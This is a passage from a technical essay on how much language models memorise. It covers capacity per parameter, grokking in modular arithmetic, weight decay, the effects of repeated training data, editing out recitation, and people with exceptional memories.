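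All these networks had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. Morris and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights, but used them to test how well they could tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data. For three versions of the largest model, they used the ratio of capacity to data to predict scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. The observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. This is indirect evidence that the ratio still matters at that size, but applying 3.6 bits per parameter to a model with 70 billion weights remains an extrapolation.

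### Lower estimates from other setups

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026) used invented facts written as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France), with the last item chosen at random. They searched for the smallest network that recalled every fact. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, 2026) used sequences of 100 random bits, some of which appeared far more often in training than others. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) used random inputs, each paired with a single random answer.

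| Study | What the networks memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | 3.5–3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 1,560 to 49,920 random facts | 2.04–2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits, repeated unequally | 0.5–1 |
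| Song and Ye | One random answer per input | 0.785 |

The estimates differ partly because researchers define "stored" differently. Morris and colleagues count every bit saved, even on a string the model predicts badly. Basareh and colleagues require all the facts to be right at once, and Nguyen and colleagues count a sequence only when the model predicts at least 90% of its bits.

Training also affects how much a network can store. Basareh and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure doubled with ten times the exposure. Song and Ye trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Both make it harder to store arbitrary answers. Their networks were also tiny, with roughly 5,600 to 20,700 weights. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, their networks needed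 far wider vectors to memorise the same facts. Capacity is therefore a property of a network together with its training procedure, as Morris and colleagues define it.

### Bits for each token read

In the podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel applied this kind of arithmetic to Llama 3 70B, a later Llama model with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 16 bits per weight, its weights take up

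70 billion × 16 = 1.12 trillion bits,

or about 0.07 bits for each token it read. This counts the size of the file. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the weights could hold 252 billion bits of information about the training data, or 0.017 bits per token, which is one bit for every 60 tokens. At Song and Ye's 0.785 it would be 0.004.

The same 252 billion bits would hold 23 billion tokens of Morris and colleagues' random strings, about 0.15% of the number Llama 3 was trained on. Real text takes less room, because a model that has learned the patterns of English can already predict much of it. If each token still needed 2 bits, weights that stored nothing else could hold 126 billion tokens, or 0.8% of the total. The weights must also store those patterns, so the model cannot have kept most of its training text word for word.

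A network that stores an average of 0.017 bits per token can store much more about some tokens than others. Morris and colleagues trained a network with 20 million weights on more English text than it could store. It memorised the passages with the rarest words most, and it could reproduce one string of Japanese in full from its first token. Seventeen of the 20 most memorised passages contained text in a language other than English.

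Patel compared the 0.07 bits with the 320 kilobytes of activations that the model keeps for each token in its prompt, which is 35 million times as much. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, agreed that the weights hold only a "hazy recollection" of the training text, while a model has direct access to its prompt. He thinks that models might work better with less stored knowledge.

The ratio of 35 million exaggerates the contrast. Picking one token out of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes at most 15.6 bits, so most of the 320 kilobytes can't be separate information about the text. They hold an expanded representation of the token's meaning in context, for later use. Comparing 15.6 bits with 0.017 bits gives a ratio of about 900, which is still enough to explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better with the chapter in its prompt.

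### When real text outgrows the memory

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web pages, which they split into 64-token passages and removed duplicates from. As they added passages, unintended memorisation rose until it neared the network's capacity. Beyond that point, memorisation fell and the loss on new passages improved.

They also gave the networks the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the networks continued it exactly. Networks trained on very small sets did so for every training passage. Those trained on the largest sets succeeded no more often on training passages than on unseen ones, so general knowledge of such text could account for practically all their successes.

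Part of the fall in memorisation may come from the way it was measured. The reference was a larger model trained on all the data, and the measure counts a detail as memorised only if the network predicts the passage better than this reference does. Suppose the reference needs 200 bits to encode a passage, and a small network would need 230 without memorising any of it. If the small network stores 20 bits of detail, it needs 210, but the measure records zero memorisation because 210 is still more than 200.

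The loss on new text rose as the training set approached the network's capacity and fell once the training set exceeded it. This is an example of double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the size of the model, the amount of data or the length of training changes. Morris and colleagues theorise that the second fall happens because a network that can no longer store examples individually has to share information between them, and the shared information also helps with new examples.

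Double descent also appeared with random strings, which have no general pattern to learn. The best possible prediction for a new random string is that all tokens are equally likely, which gives a loss of 11 bits per token. A network that has memorised other strings may do worse, because it can give a high probability to a token it saw in one of them. When the loss on new strings falls again, the network is only making fewer of these confident mistakes. So a second descent does not prove that a network has found a general pattern, although for real text the better predictions do require one.

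Adding data fills a network's memory, but it also makes averages more accurate. In the example of the noisy mentions, an average of 10,000 is more accurate than an average of 100 even for a system with unlimited storage. The best evidence that capacity itself matters is that networks of different sizes started to generalise at different amounts of data, each at about its own capacity. Whether a network must run out of room before it generalises is easier to test on a task with an exact rule.

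### Grokking

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 97, numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 50 + 60 is 13. A network that receives each number as an arbitrary symbol can memorise some of the sums or learn the rule that gives the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of the table for this and similar operations. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network saw half of the 9,312 equations and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and became nearly perfect only after almost a million. They called this late generalisation grokking. The loss on the unseen equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so this was also double descent over training time.

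Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96, and dividing them is the same as subtracting modulo 96, except that the symbols have different names.

Later work by Nanda and colleagues in 2023 identified the rule that a network had learned for modular addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a sparse Fourier circuit, meaning that it uses only a few waves. As with the months of the year, the network places the numbers on circles. On a circle with k cycles, the number a has the angle 2πka/97, and adding b is a rotation by 2πkb/97. The network can compute the combined angle with the rule

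cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so a small error could change the choice. Adding the score for k = 30 gives the right answer a total of 2 and the best wrong answer 1.88. A few more waves widen the gap. The circuit works for every pair of numbers, including pairs not in the training data. Song and Ye note that Nanda and colleagues could track the circuit forming before accuracy on new sums improved, so the weights change more gradually than the sudden jump in accuracy suggests.

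### Room to spare

Power and colleagues' network could have stored all the answers in the half of the table it saw, so a lack of capacity cannot have forced it to find the rule. Each answer is one of 97 numbers and takes 6.6 bits to store, so the answers to the 4,656 training equations contained about 31,000 bits. The network had roughly 400,000 weights. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 1.4 million bits, 47 times as much as it needed. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, it could have stored the answers ten times over.

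Morris and colleagues also use the word grokking for what begins when a model's capacity fills. They compare models trained on different amounts of data, whereas Power and colleagues followed a run over time on the same data.

Song and Ye studied the role of size by timing two processes separately. For each network they measured how many passes through the data it took to learn modular division well enough to answer new questions. They also measured how many it took to memorise random answers containing the same number of bits. Memorisation time depended almost entirely on the fraction f of its capacity that the data would fill, approximately as

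12.07 × e^(11.1 f) passes.

A network takes about 3,100 passes to memorise data that fill half its capacity, but only 37 to memorise data that fill a tenth. A given table fills less of a larger network's capacity, so larger networks memorise it much faster. They also find the rule faster, but the time needed to find it falls less steeply with size than the time needed to memorise the table.

The order in which networks memorise the answers and find the rule therefore changes as they grow. The smallest networks learn neither the training equations nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones find the rule before they can memorise the answers, and generalise without delay. Even larger ones memorise first and find the rule later, which is called grokking. For equations modulo 107, Song and Ye estimate that a network with about 137,000 weights has 2.8 times the capacity it needs to store its training answers,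 yet it generalised without delay in at least one of ten runs. Spare capacity lets a network memorise first only if it also memorises quickly enough.

Across ten prime numbers, the network size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which every run began to show a delay. The delay consistently started at a smaller size than predicted, typically 32% smaller. Extrapolating their formulas, Song and Ye predicted that no network, however large, would consistently grok for primes above about 168, because larger tables take longer to memorise. They did find consistent grokking in a few cases up to 191, but not at any size they tried for 193, 197 or 199. At 199, at least one run in ten generalised without delay even with 10 million weights, enough to store the training answers about 50 times over.

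Filling a network's memory is not enough to make it generalise either. Networks trained on random strings fill up without learning anything general. Power and colleagues also trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and these never found a rule within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. For real text, capacity may still determine when memorising stops helping. The arithmetic experiments show only that other pressures can also move a network from memorising to generalising.

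### Weight decay and training time

A network that already answers every training question correctly seems to have no reason to change. One source of pressure is weight decay. In its simplest form, each training step changes a weight w to

(1 − ηλ)w − ηg,

where g is the gradient, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Early in training the gradient dominates and the network fits the data by whatever means is fastest. As *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) explains, weight decay becomes the main source of change once the training loss is low. It then gradually favours solutions that give the same answers with smaller weights. A circuit that handles all the sums together can do this more cheaply than a separate memory for each one.

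Weight decay can push a network to lose detail even though the next-token loss does not. It also accounts for much of the delay before the network generalises. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1, this takes 10,000 steps. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived that the delay in linear models is inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, and found the same scaling in modular addition.

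More weight decay is not always better. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports results for 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay on addition modulo 23. One network, with a decay of 0.00003, only memorised the training sums. Another, with 0.00012, passed 90% accuracy on new sums after 8,300 updates. A third, with 0.00125, lost the training sums it had already learned. The learning rates also differed, and the first network might have generalised with more time. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) likewise found that only a narrow range of decay worked well.

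Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced grokking to the overall size of the weights, which affects the training loss and the loss on new data differently. They used this account to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic, so a long delay before generalising is not inevitable.

Late generalisation doesn't require weight decay either. Power and colleagues switched it off for their best-known run, to show how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, adding weight decay more than halved the data that the networks needed, compared with most other changes they tried, and random noise in the updates also helped. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also presents a model that generalises late without weight decay. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found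 late generalisation in linear regression, so no explanation specific to neural networks can cover every case.

Training for longer can partly make up for missing data. For one operation, when networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At 45% per point, removing five points would make generalising take about 6.4 times as long. These long delays may not occur in large language models, because they usually train on most of their text only a few times, whereas these networks trained on every equation thousands of times.

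More training can also make a network better at memorising. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all their random sequences with new ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million weights, memorised some new sequences after one presentation, but by the end it had lost the original ones. The researchers then restored the earlier weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately, and kept the newer weights that pass information between positions. Recall of the original sequences rose above chance. The network had stored those sequences mainly in the feed-forward layers and had learned a reusable way of reading sequences in its other weights.

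### More features than dimensions

The number of weights limits how much a network can store, and the length of its vectors limits how cleanly it can use what it has stored. Vectors of 1,000 numbers can point in at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If each feature, such as "is a fruit" or "is plural", needed its own perpendicular direction, a model could represent only 1,000 features at a time. In superposition, the model uses directions that are only close to perpendicular, which lets it represent many more features, but the features interfere with one another.

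Storing three features in two dimensions makes them interfere with each other. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5, and we read each feature by taking the dot product with its direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, it reads 1 and the others read −0.5. Treating negative readings as zero removes this error. But if the first two features are both present with strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is half its true strength.

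In many dimensions, the interference between two features is much smaller. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions. If k other features are present with strength 1 and their contributions are independent, the typical error in a reading is √(k/d). In 1,000 dimensions, ten other features give an error of 0.1, and 250 give 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features are rare, so that few are present in the same text.

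Basareh and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their own networks needed surprisingly few dimensions. A one-layer network with 19 numbers per vector recalled 49,920 random facts about 16,640 entities. This is consistent with storing a fixed number of bits per parameter, because each entity has its own vector, and the table of these vectors contained 99% of the weights. Recall also tolerates interference well, since the right answer only has to score higher than the others.

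The number of dimensions the network needed depended less on the number of entities than on how many facts it had to store about each. Six dimensions were enough to store one fact about each of 9,216 entities. Storing the same number of facts about only 144 entities, with 64 unrelated facts about each, took about 46 dimensions. A short vector can give a large number of entities distinguishable positions, but it has too few dimensions to store many independent properties of each.

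## What changes when memorised text is added or removed

If a language model has limited storage, memorised text may leave less room for structure that would help it with new text. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy, think a good memory is a handicap in itself. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy argued that people benefit from being bad at memorising because it forces them to look for general patterns. A language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after one reading, and Karpathy thinks such memories probably distract models.

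He distinguishes the knowledge a model picks up in training from the problem-solving methods it learns. He would like to keep mainly the methods, in a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion weights that looks up facts as needed. He concedes that the core would need some basic knowledge, because a system that had to look up everything couldn't think anything through.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis will turn out to be wrong. He accepts that carrying unneeded knowledge takes extra computation, but doubts that it gets in the way of thinking. He writes that he would make worse judgements if he were equally clever but knew far less. He and Karpathy also disagree about why the models helping Karpathy kept trying to use a standard piece of code for spreading training over several processors when Karpathy had written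 his own version. Karpathy blames the models' memory of how everyone else does it. Mowshowitz has seen the same habit, but attributes it to the models' inability to override their expectations with what a user tells them.

In the example of the noisy mentions, storing all 100 did no harm as long as the prediction used their average. In a real model, memorising text might interfere with learning, or the memorised text might distort predictions after training. Researchers can test for the first problem by adding memorised text to the training data, and for the second by removing memorised text from a finished model.

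### People with exceptional memories

The best-known picture of perfect recall is Jorge Luis Borges's 1942 short story about Ireneo Funes, a young man who, after a fall from a horse, remembers everything he perceives. It bothers Funes that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the dog seen from the front at 3:15. The narrator suspects that Funes cannot really think, because thinking means ignoring differences. But Funes's inability to ignore details does not follow from his perfect memory.

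The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a real case in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). He studied Solomon Shereshevsky for about thirty years and found no clear limit to how much he could memorise. Shereshevsky once learned a table of digits whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on by picturing it, without noticing the rule. He also had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing. This fits Karpathy's claim, but Shereshevsky also had strong synaesthesia. Sounds gave him colours and tastes, and words called up vivid images that distracted him as he read. The images could have caused his difficulties even if he had forgotten things at a normal rate. One case cannot show whether his memory or his synaesthesia was the cause, or how often the two occur together.

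People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) can recall what they did on particular dates decades ago. The systematic review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* covers twenty studies. In one of them, 98% of the details that researchers could check were correct. LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, found that people with HSAM recalled no more events from a week earlier than other people did, but far more from the distant past. They seem to take in about as much as anyone else and forget less of it, so studying them is a good way to test whether forgetting helps.

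Group studies of people with HSAM do not report poor general reasoning, which we would expect if people needed to forget in order to abstract. The same researchers tested verbal fluency, attention, perception and visual working memory, among other abilities, in *A Cognitive Assessment of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (2016). In *Scientific Reports on Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, their centre at the University of California, Irvine, summarises the result by saying that people with HSAM had no advantage in other tests of memory. *Individuals with highly superior autobiographical memory do not show enhanced creative thinking* (Daviddi, Orwig and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports no advantage, rather than a deficit. One woman with HSAM imagined her own future in more detail than the controls, but performed about as well as they did when imagining scenes unrelated to her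 life.

These studies are evidence against a severe handicap, but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the tests do not ask people to form a new concept from many examples. An abstract from a meeting of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society is more relevant. Its hypothesis is that people with weak memory for episodes are better at finding patterns across them. Such a study can compare many people within the normal range of memory, whereas HSAM is extremely rare.

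People with HSAM may also keep their memories from interfering with each other. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* that people with HSAM have unusually strong control over which memories reach awareness. If so, they would resemble the system that stores all 100 mentions but predicts from the average, and would be quite unlike Funes.

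### Reading a little of the text too often

Researchers can control how much a language model memorises. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of these tokens appeared once, and the other 10% came from a small set of text repeated many times. The researchers changed the size of this set to vary the number of repeats while keeping the total amount of repeated text the same. They then measured the loss on text outside the training data.

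A model with 800 million weights did worst when it was trained on 100 million tokens about 100 times each. Its loss was then nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million weights trained without repetition. Repeating a larger set a few times or a tiny set thousands of times did little damage. The damage was greatest at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero, which means it had just become able to reproduce the text.

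Hernandez and colleagues offer some rough arithmetic to explain why training would lead to a worse model. They measure loss in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. An 800-million-weight model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, a model half its size about 2.2, and a model reciting memorised text 0. If memorising the repeated tenth makes the larger model as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

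0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly better than 2.0. Gradient descent lowers the training loss, so it can favour memorising even when predictions on new text suffer.

They suspect that the damage is greatest when the model can only just memorise the repeated text and uses much of its capacity to do so. The capacity estimates make this doubtful. At 2.0 nats per token, 100 million tokens contain about 290 million bits. This is a tenth of what 800 million weights could hold at 3.6 bits each, and about a third of what they could hold at the 1 bit per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts seen 100 times. Memorising the text would leave most of the storage free, yet the model performed as if it had lost more than half its weights.

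### Damage to copying

Some abilities worsened much more than the overall loss did. Transformers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads as the simplest mechanism for copying from a prompt. If "ter" followed "Pot" earlier in the text, an induction head at the next "Pot" attends to that "ter" and makes it more likely as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, because the text to copy is in the activations and the weights store only the method for copying it.

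To measure copying, Hernandez and colleagues gave their models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book eleven times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, and the number of repeats was the most harmful one, some models copied as badly as models with a third as many weights. The same repetition harmed predictions on ordinary new text by at most as much as removing 15% of the weights. In the worst cases, the models predicted the last copy of the paragraph no better than earlier ones. A score for how well attention heads find an earlier match for the current text also fell, on average by as much as if about a third of the weights had been removed, although the paper gives the figure as half in another passage.

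The effect is easy to see in very small models. A one-layer model trained without repeated text gave the right ending a probability above 97% the last three times "Pot" began the name "Potters". A similar model trained with 10% repeated text gave it less than 4%.

The head scores are weaker evidence than these failures to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* found that models with an added copying component copied better but had fewer induction heads, 4 instead of 13 to 15 in one test. A model can therefore have fewer induction heads and still be able to copy. Hernandez and colleagues also could not establish whether the remaining induction heads were less active or other heads were interfering with them.

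After further training on computer code, models quickly forgot most of the repeated text, but the harm remained. An 800-million-parameter model that had trained on 50% repeats did worse on code than a new model trained from scratch, by a gap equivalent to a 1.6-fold difference in model size. If the memorised text had only been taking up room, forgetting it should have closed this gap. Some of the damage must therefore come from what the model failed to learn, or learned badly, while it was memorising.

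Repetition within a single prompt has the opposite effect on copying, because a model can predict the second copy from the first. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses this to train models that are poor at retrieving details from earlier in a text. The method copies passages averaging 64 tokens to a later point in the same training text. Training only on copying improved retrieval but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

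### Repetition in newer models

Hernandez and colleagues trained models of all sizes on the same number of tokens, so the small models trained for much longer than usual and the large ones too little. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on models with 34 to 344 million weights. Their main comparison used 20 tokens per weight, a common recommendation. Again, 10% of the tokens were repeats. The smallest model did worst when about 50,000 tokens were repeated 1,400 times, and the largest when about 4.5 million tokens were repeated 155 times.

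In the most harmful cases, the loss rose by only 1% to 4%, but loss falls so slowly with extra computation that even this small rise matters. The largest model did no better than one trained without repetition using 67% of the computation, and the smallest did no better than one using 81%. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat these percentages as estimates because they depend on a curve fitted to six models. They consider the peak at an intermediate number of repeats a more reliable finding.

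The peak again comes well before there is enough repeated text to fill the network. The largest model's loss was about 3 nats per token, so storing 4.5 million tokens would take about 20 million bits. That is less than 2% of the capacity of 344 million weights at 3.6 bits each, or about 6% at 1 bit each. So memorised and general structure do not seem to compete mainly for storage. They may compete for the updates made during a limited amount of training, or for particular parts of the network such as attention heads.

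Chudnovsky and colleagues also found the peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads. Their learner sees only some of the inputs that determine the answer, so the unseen inputs act like the peculiarities of the noisy mentions. These peculiarities are independent across different examples but identical in every copy of the same example. Copying an example r times multiplies its weight by r and its contribution to the variance of the error by r².

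The same thing happens to a simple average. The table gives the expected squared error of an average over 1,000 mentions, 100 of which may be copies.

| The last 100 mentions | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 100 different mentions | 0.0010 |
| 10 mentions, 10 copies of each | 0.0019 |
| 1 mention, 100 copies | 0.0109 |

Concentrating the copies on fewer mentions always makes an average worse. Unlike an average, a regression with many adjustable numbers can fit a very small repeated set separately and leave its other predictions almost unaffected. The damage to the regression is therefore greatest when the repeated set has enough influence to distort the predictions but is too large to fit separately.

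It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models. In the fitted trend, doubling a model's size roughly halves the number of repeats that does the most harm. At about 60 billion weights, that number would reach one, meaning no repetition, so the trend must change before that size.

Repeating a whole training set is less harmful than repeating a small part of it very often. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work by Muennighoff and others in which reading everything up to about four times cost almost nothing. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion weights on between 1 and 16 passes through their data. The simplest formula they fitted to the loss is

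E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of weights, U the number of different tokens and R the number of extra passes. The other letters are constants. Repeated tokens still help, because they reduce the third term just as new ones would. The last term is a penalty that grows with each pass and is larger for bigger models and smaller data sets.

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant P by about 70%. Weight decay also helped networks generalise in the arithmetic experiments.

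Repeating text in training can help a model generalise as well as memorise. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) mixed repeated children's stories into the training data of models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. The repetition made the models better at predicting new stories, but also made them memorise the repeated ones. The paper's training method steers the memorising into a designated set of neurons. Switching those neurons off reduced the memorisation and kept the improvement on new stories.

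### Finding the weights used for recitation

Ordinary models have no neurons set aside for memorised text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a division between memorised text and the rest of what a trained model has learned by measuring how sensitive the loss is to changes in the model's weights.

Suppose that somebody shifts a model's weights by a small amount ε in some direction, starting from a point where the loss is at a minimum. The loss then rises by about

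½cε²,

where c is the curvature in that direction. With a curvature of 1, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005. With a curvature of 100, it raises the loss by 0.5.

A single memorised passage has very high curvature along some directions, because reciting it depends on exact values of the weights. Averaged over many texts, the curvature along these directions can be lower than along directions that all the texts share. For example, if 1,000 texts each have a curvature of 1 along one direction, the average is 1. If one of them is a memorised passage with a curvature of 100 along a second direction, and the other 999 have none, the average there is 0.1. The second direction has a hundred times the curvature of the first for the memorised passage, but a tenth of it on average. Chatterjee's gradients behave in a similar way.

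A model with billions of weights has too many pairs of weights to calculate its curvature exactly. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation that treats each table of weights separately. They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. For each table, they recorded the activations entering it and the gradients at its output, which measure how much changes there affect the loss. They then found the main patterns in the activations and in the gradients, and the strength of each pattern. Each pairing of an activation pattern with a gradient pattern is one component of the table, and its approximate curvature is the product of the two strengths.

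If the input patterns have strengths 3 and 1 and the output patterns 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The edit keeps components in order of curvature, highest first, until they make up 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Here the first component alone accounts for 60%, so the edit would remove the other three. Merullo and colleagues applied this to two of the tables in the feed-forward part of layers 23 to 25, out of 32. They chose these layers and the 60% threshold by trying different settings on half of their memorised passages, then tested the edit on the other half.

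### What the edited model could still do

Before the edit, the model could exactly reproduce the next 48 tokens of almost every test passage from its training data. Afterwards it could do so for only 3.4% of them. It also lost most of its ability to finish famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings. An older method that trains a model to forget particular passages left 60% of the quotations intact, while the edit left 16.1%. The components that the edit removed must therefore help the model recite text in general, not only the passages used to select them.

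The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit. In closed-book questions the model must recall the fact from its weights, and in open-book questions the prompt contains it.

| Ability | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Recitation | Historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Arithmetic | School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
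| Arithmetic | Calculations with several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Closed-book facts | TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Closed-book facts | PopQA | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Open-book facts | TriviaQA with the relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Open-book facts | OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Logic | True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logic | Spotting invalid arguments | 54.0 | 52.0 |

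The results on the two versions of TriviaQA show that the edit impaired the model's ability to supply facts from its weights much more than its ability to find them in a prompt. This fits the distinction between weights and activations. The effect also varied with the type of fact. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few percentage points at most, while accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78% of its original value.

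The improvement on true-or-false expressions that Merullo and colleagues highlight is weak evidence of better reasoning. The edited model got 12 more answers right out of 250. In the example they print, it makes the same mistake as the original model, evaluating "False or not True" as true, but still reaches the right answer because a second mistake, about which operation comes first, happens to cancel the first.

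The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss by about 0.26 bits per token. It suppresses memorised text but may not erase it. Merullo and colleagues warn that recitation may return with further training, and in another test, changing the position of the prompts increased the length of text that the edited model could recite from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

Merullo and colleagues also tried finding these components with singular value decomposition, the method behind LSA, instead of curvature. Removing the weakest patterns from the weight tables of one layer reduced recitation of training passages to 3.0% and of quotations to 17.5%, and harmed ordinary predictions slightly less than the curvature method did. The strongest patterns in a table of weights, like those in a table of word counts, seem to hold mostly what many texts share.

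Removing memorised labels clearly improved generalisation in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The edit cut the share of these images given their memorised wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, nearly halfway to the 77.2% achieved by a classifier trained without random labels. These memorised labels were deliberately wrong, whereas most of what a language model memorises is real text, some of which helps it answer questions.

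### Why arithmetic went too

The damage to arithmetic was very specific. In a word problem about how many sheep three cities have together, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and set up the same final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

The model may have memorised many individual sums, so that arithmetic depended on the same kind of storage as recitation, or it may have learned a real method of calculation that occupies components used for little else. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell which, and cite earlier research supporting both. Low average curvature means that typical text makes little use of a component, which doesn't establish that the component stores a memorised passage. In a language model, a circuit like the one for modular addition would be idle whenever the text contained no sums, so an edit that removes rarely used components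 could destroy it along with the recited passages.

This matters for Karpathy's proposal because arithmetic seems to be part of the core rather than knowledge the model could look up. A core without these components would need a calculator as well as an external store of facts. The nearly intact open-book scores make the external store more plausible, since the edited model could still use facts it was given.

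The results of the edit give little support to the idea that memorised text interferes with a finished model's reasoning. If it did, the model should have reasoned better once it could no longer recite that text. Merullo and colleagues tested 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 percentage point on the 25 tasks that don't consist of calculating or counting. The general damage from the edit could have hidden a small benefit, but not a large one.

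The evidence that memorisation does harm during training is stronger. Repeating passages many times leaves models worse at copying from a prompt, a general skill of the kind Karpathy wants to preserve. The repeated passages gave the models almost nothing new to learn after the first few readings, so this result doesn't show that knowledge itself is harmful. The edit shows only what one finished model relied on, so a model that never memorised so much might have learned to add in another way.

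## Rare examples that a model must memorise

A model that has read about something only once has nothing to average that mention with. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from this problem and provides the best argument against Karpathy's wish for models with worse memories. When data fall into many rare kinds, an example seen once may be the only evidence about its kind, and a learner cannot tell it from an oddity that will never recur. Feldman proved that under these conditions a learner can reach the best possible accuracy only by memorising both the useful examples and the oddities.

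### What one example is worth

Feldman considers a learner that has to label examples, for instance by deciding which photographs show birds. The birds come in many kinds, such as a common species seen from the side or a rare one half hidden by leaves. He assumes that the learner doesn't know in advance how common each kind is and often can't infer one kind's label from the others.

The cost of ignoring the kinds seen only once depends on how often they will turn up again. A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates this from simple counts. A kind that makes up a share p of the data appears exactly once in n examples with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. On average it therefore contributes

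p × np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

to the share of future cases that belong to kinds seen once. It appears exactly twice with probability ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻². If the kind is rare, the first quantity is almost exactly 2/n times the second, whatever the value of p. Adding up over all kinds gives

share of future cases from kinds seen once ≈ 2 × (number of kinds seen twice)/n.

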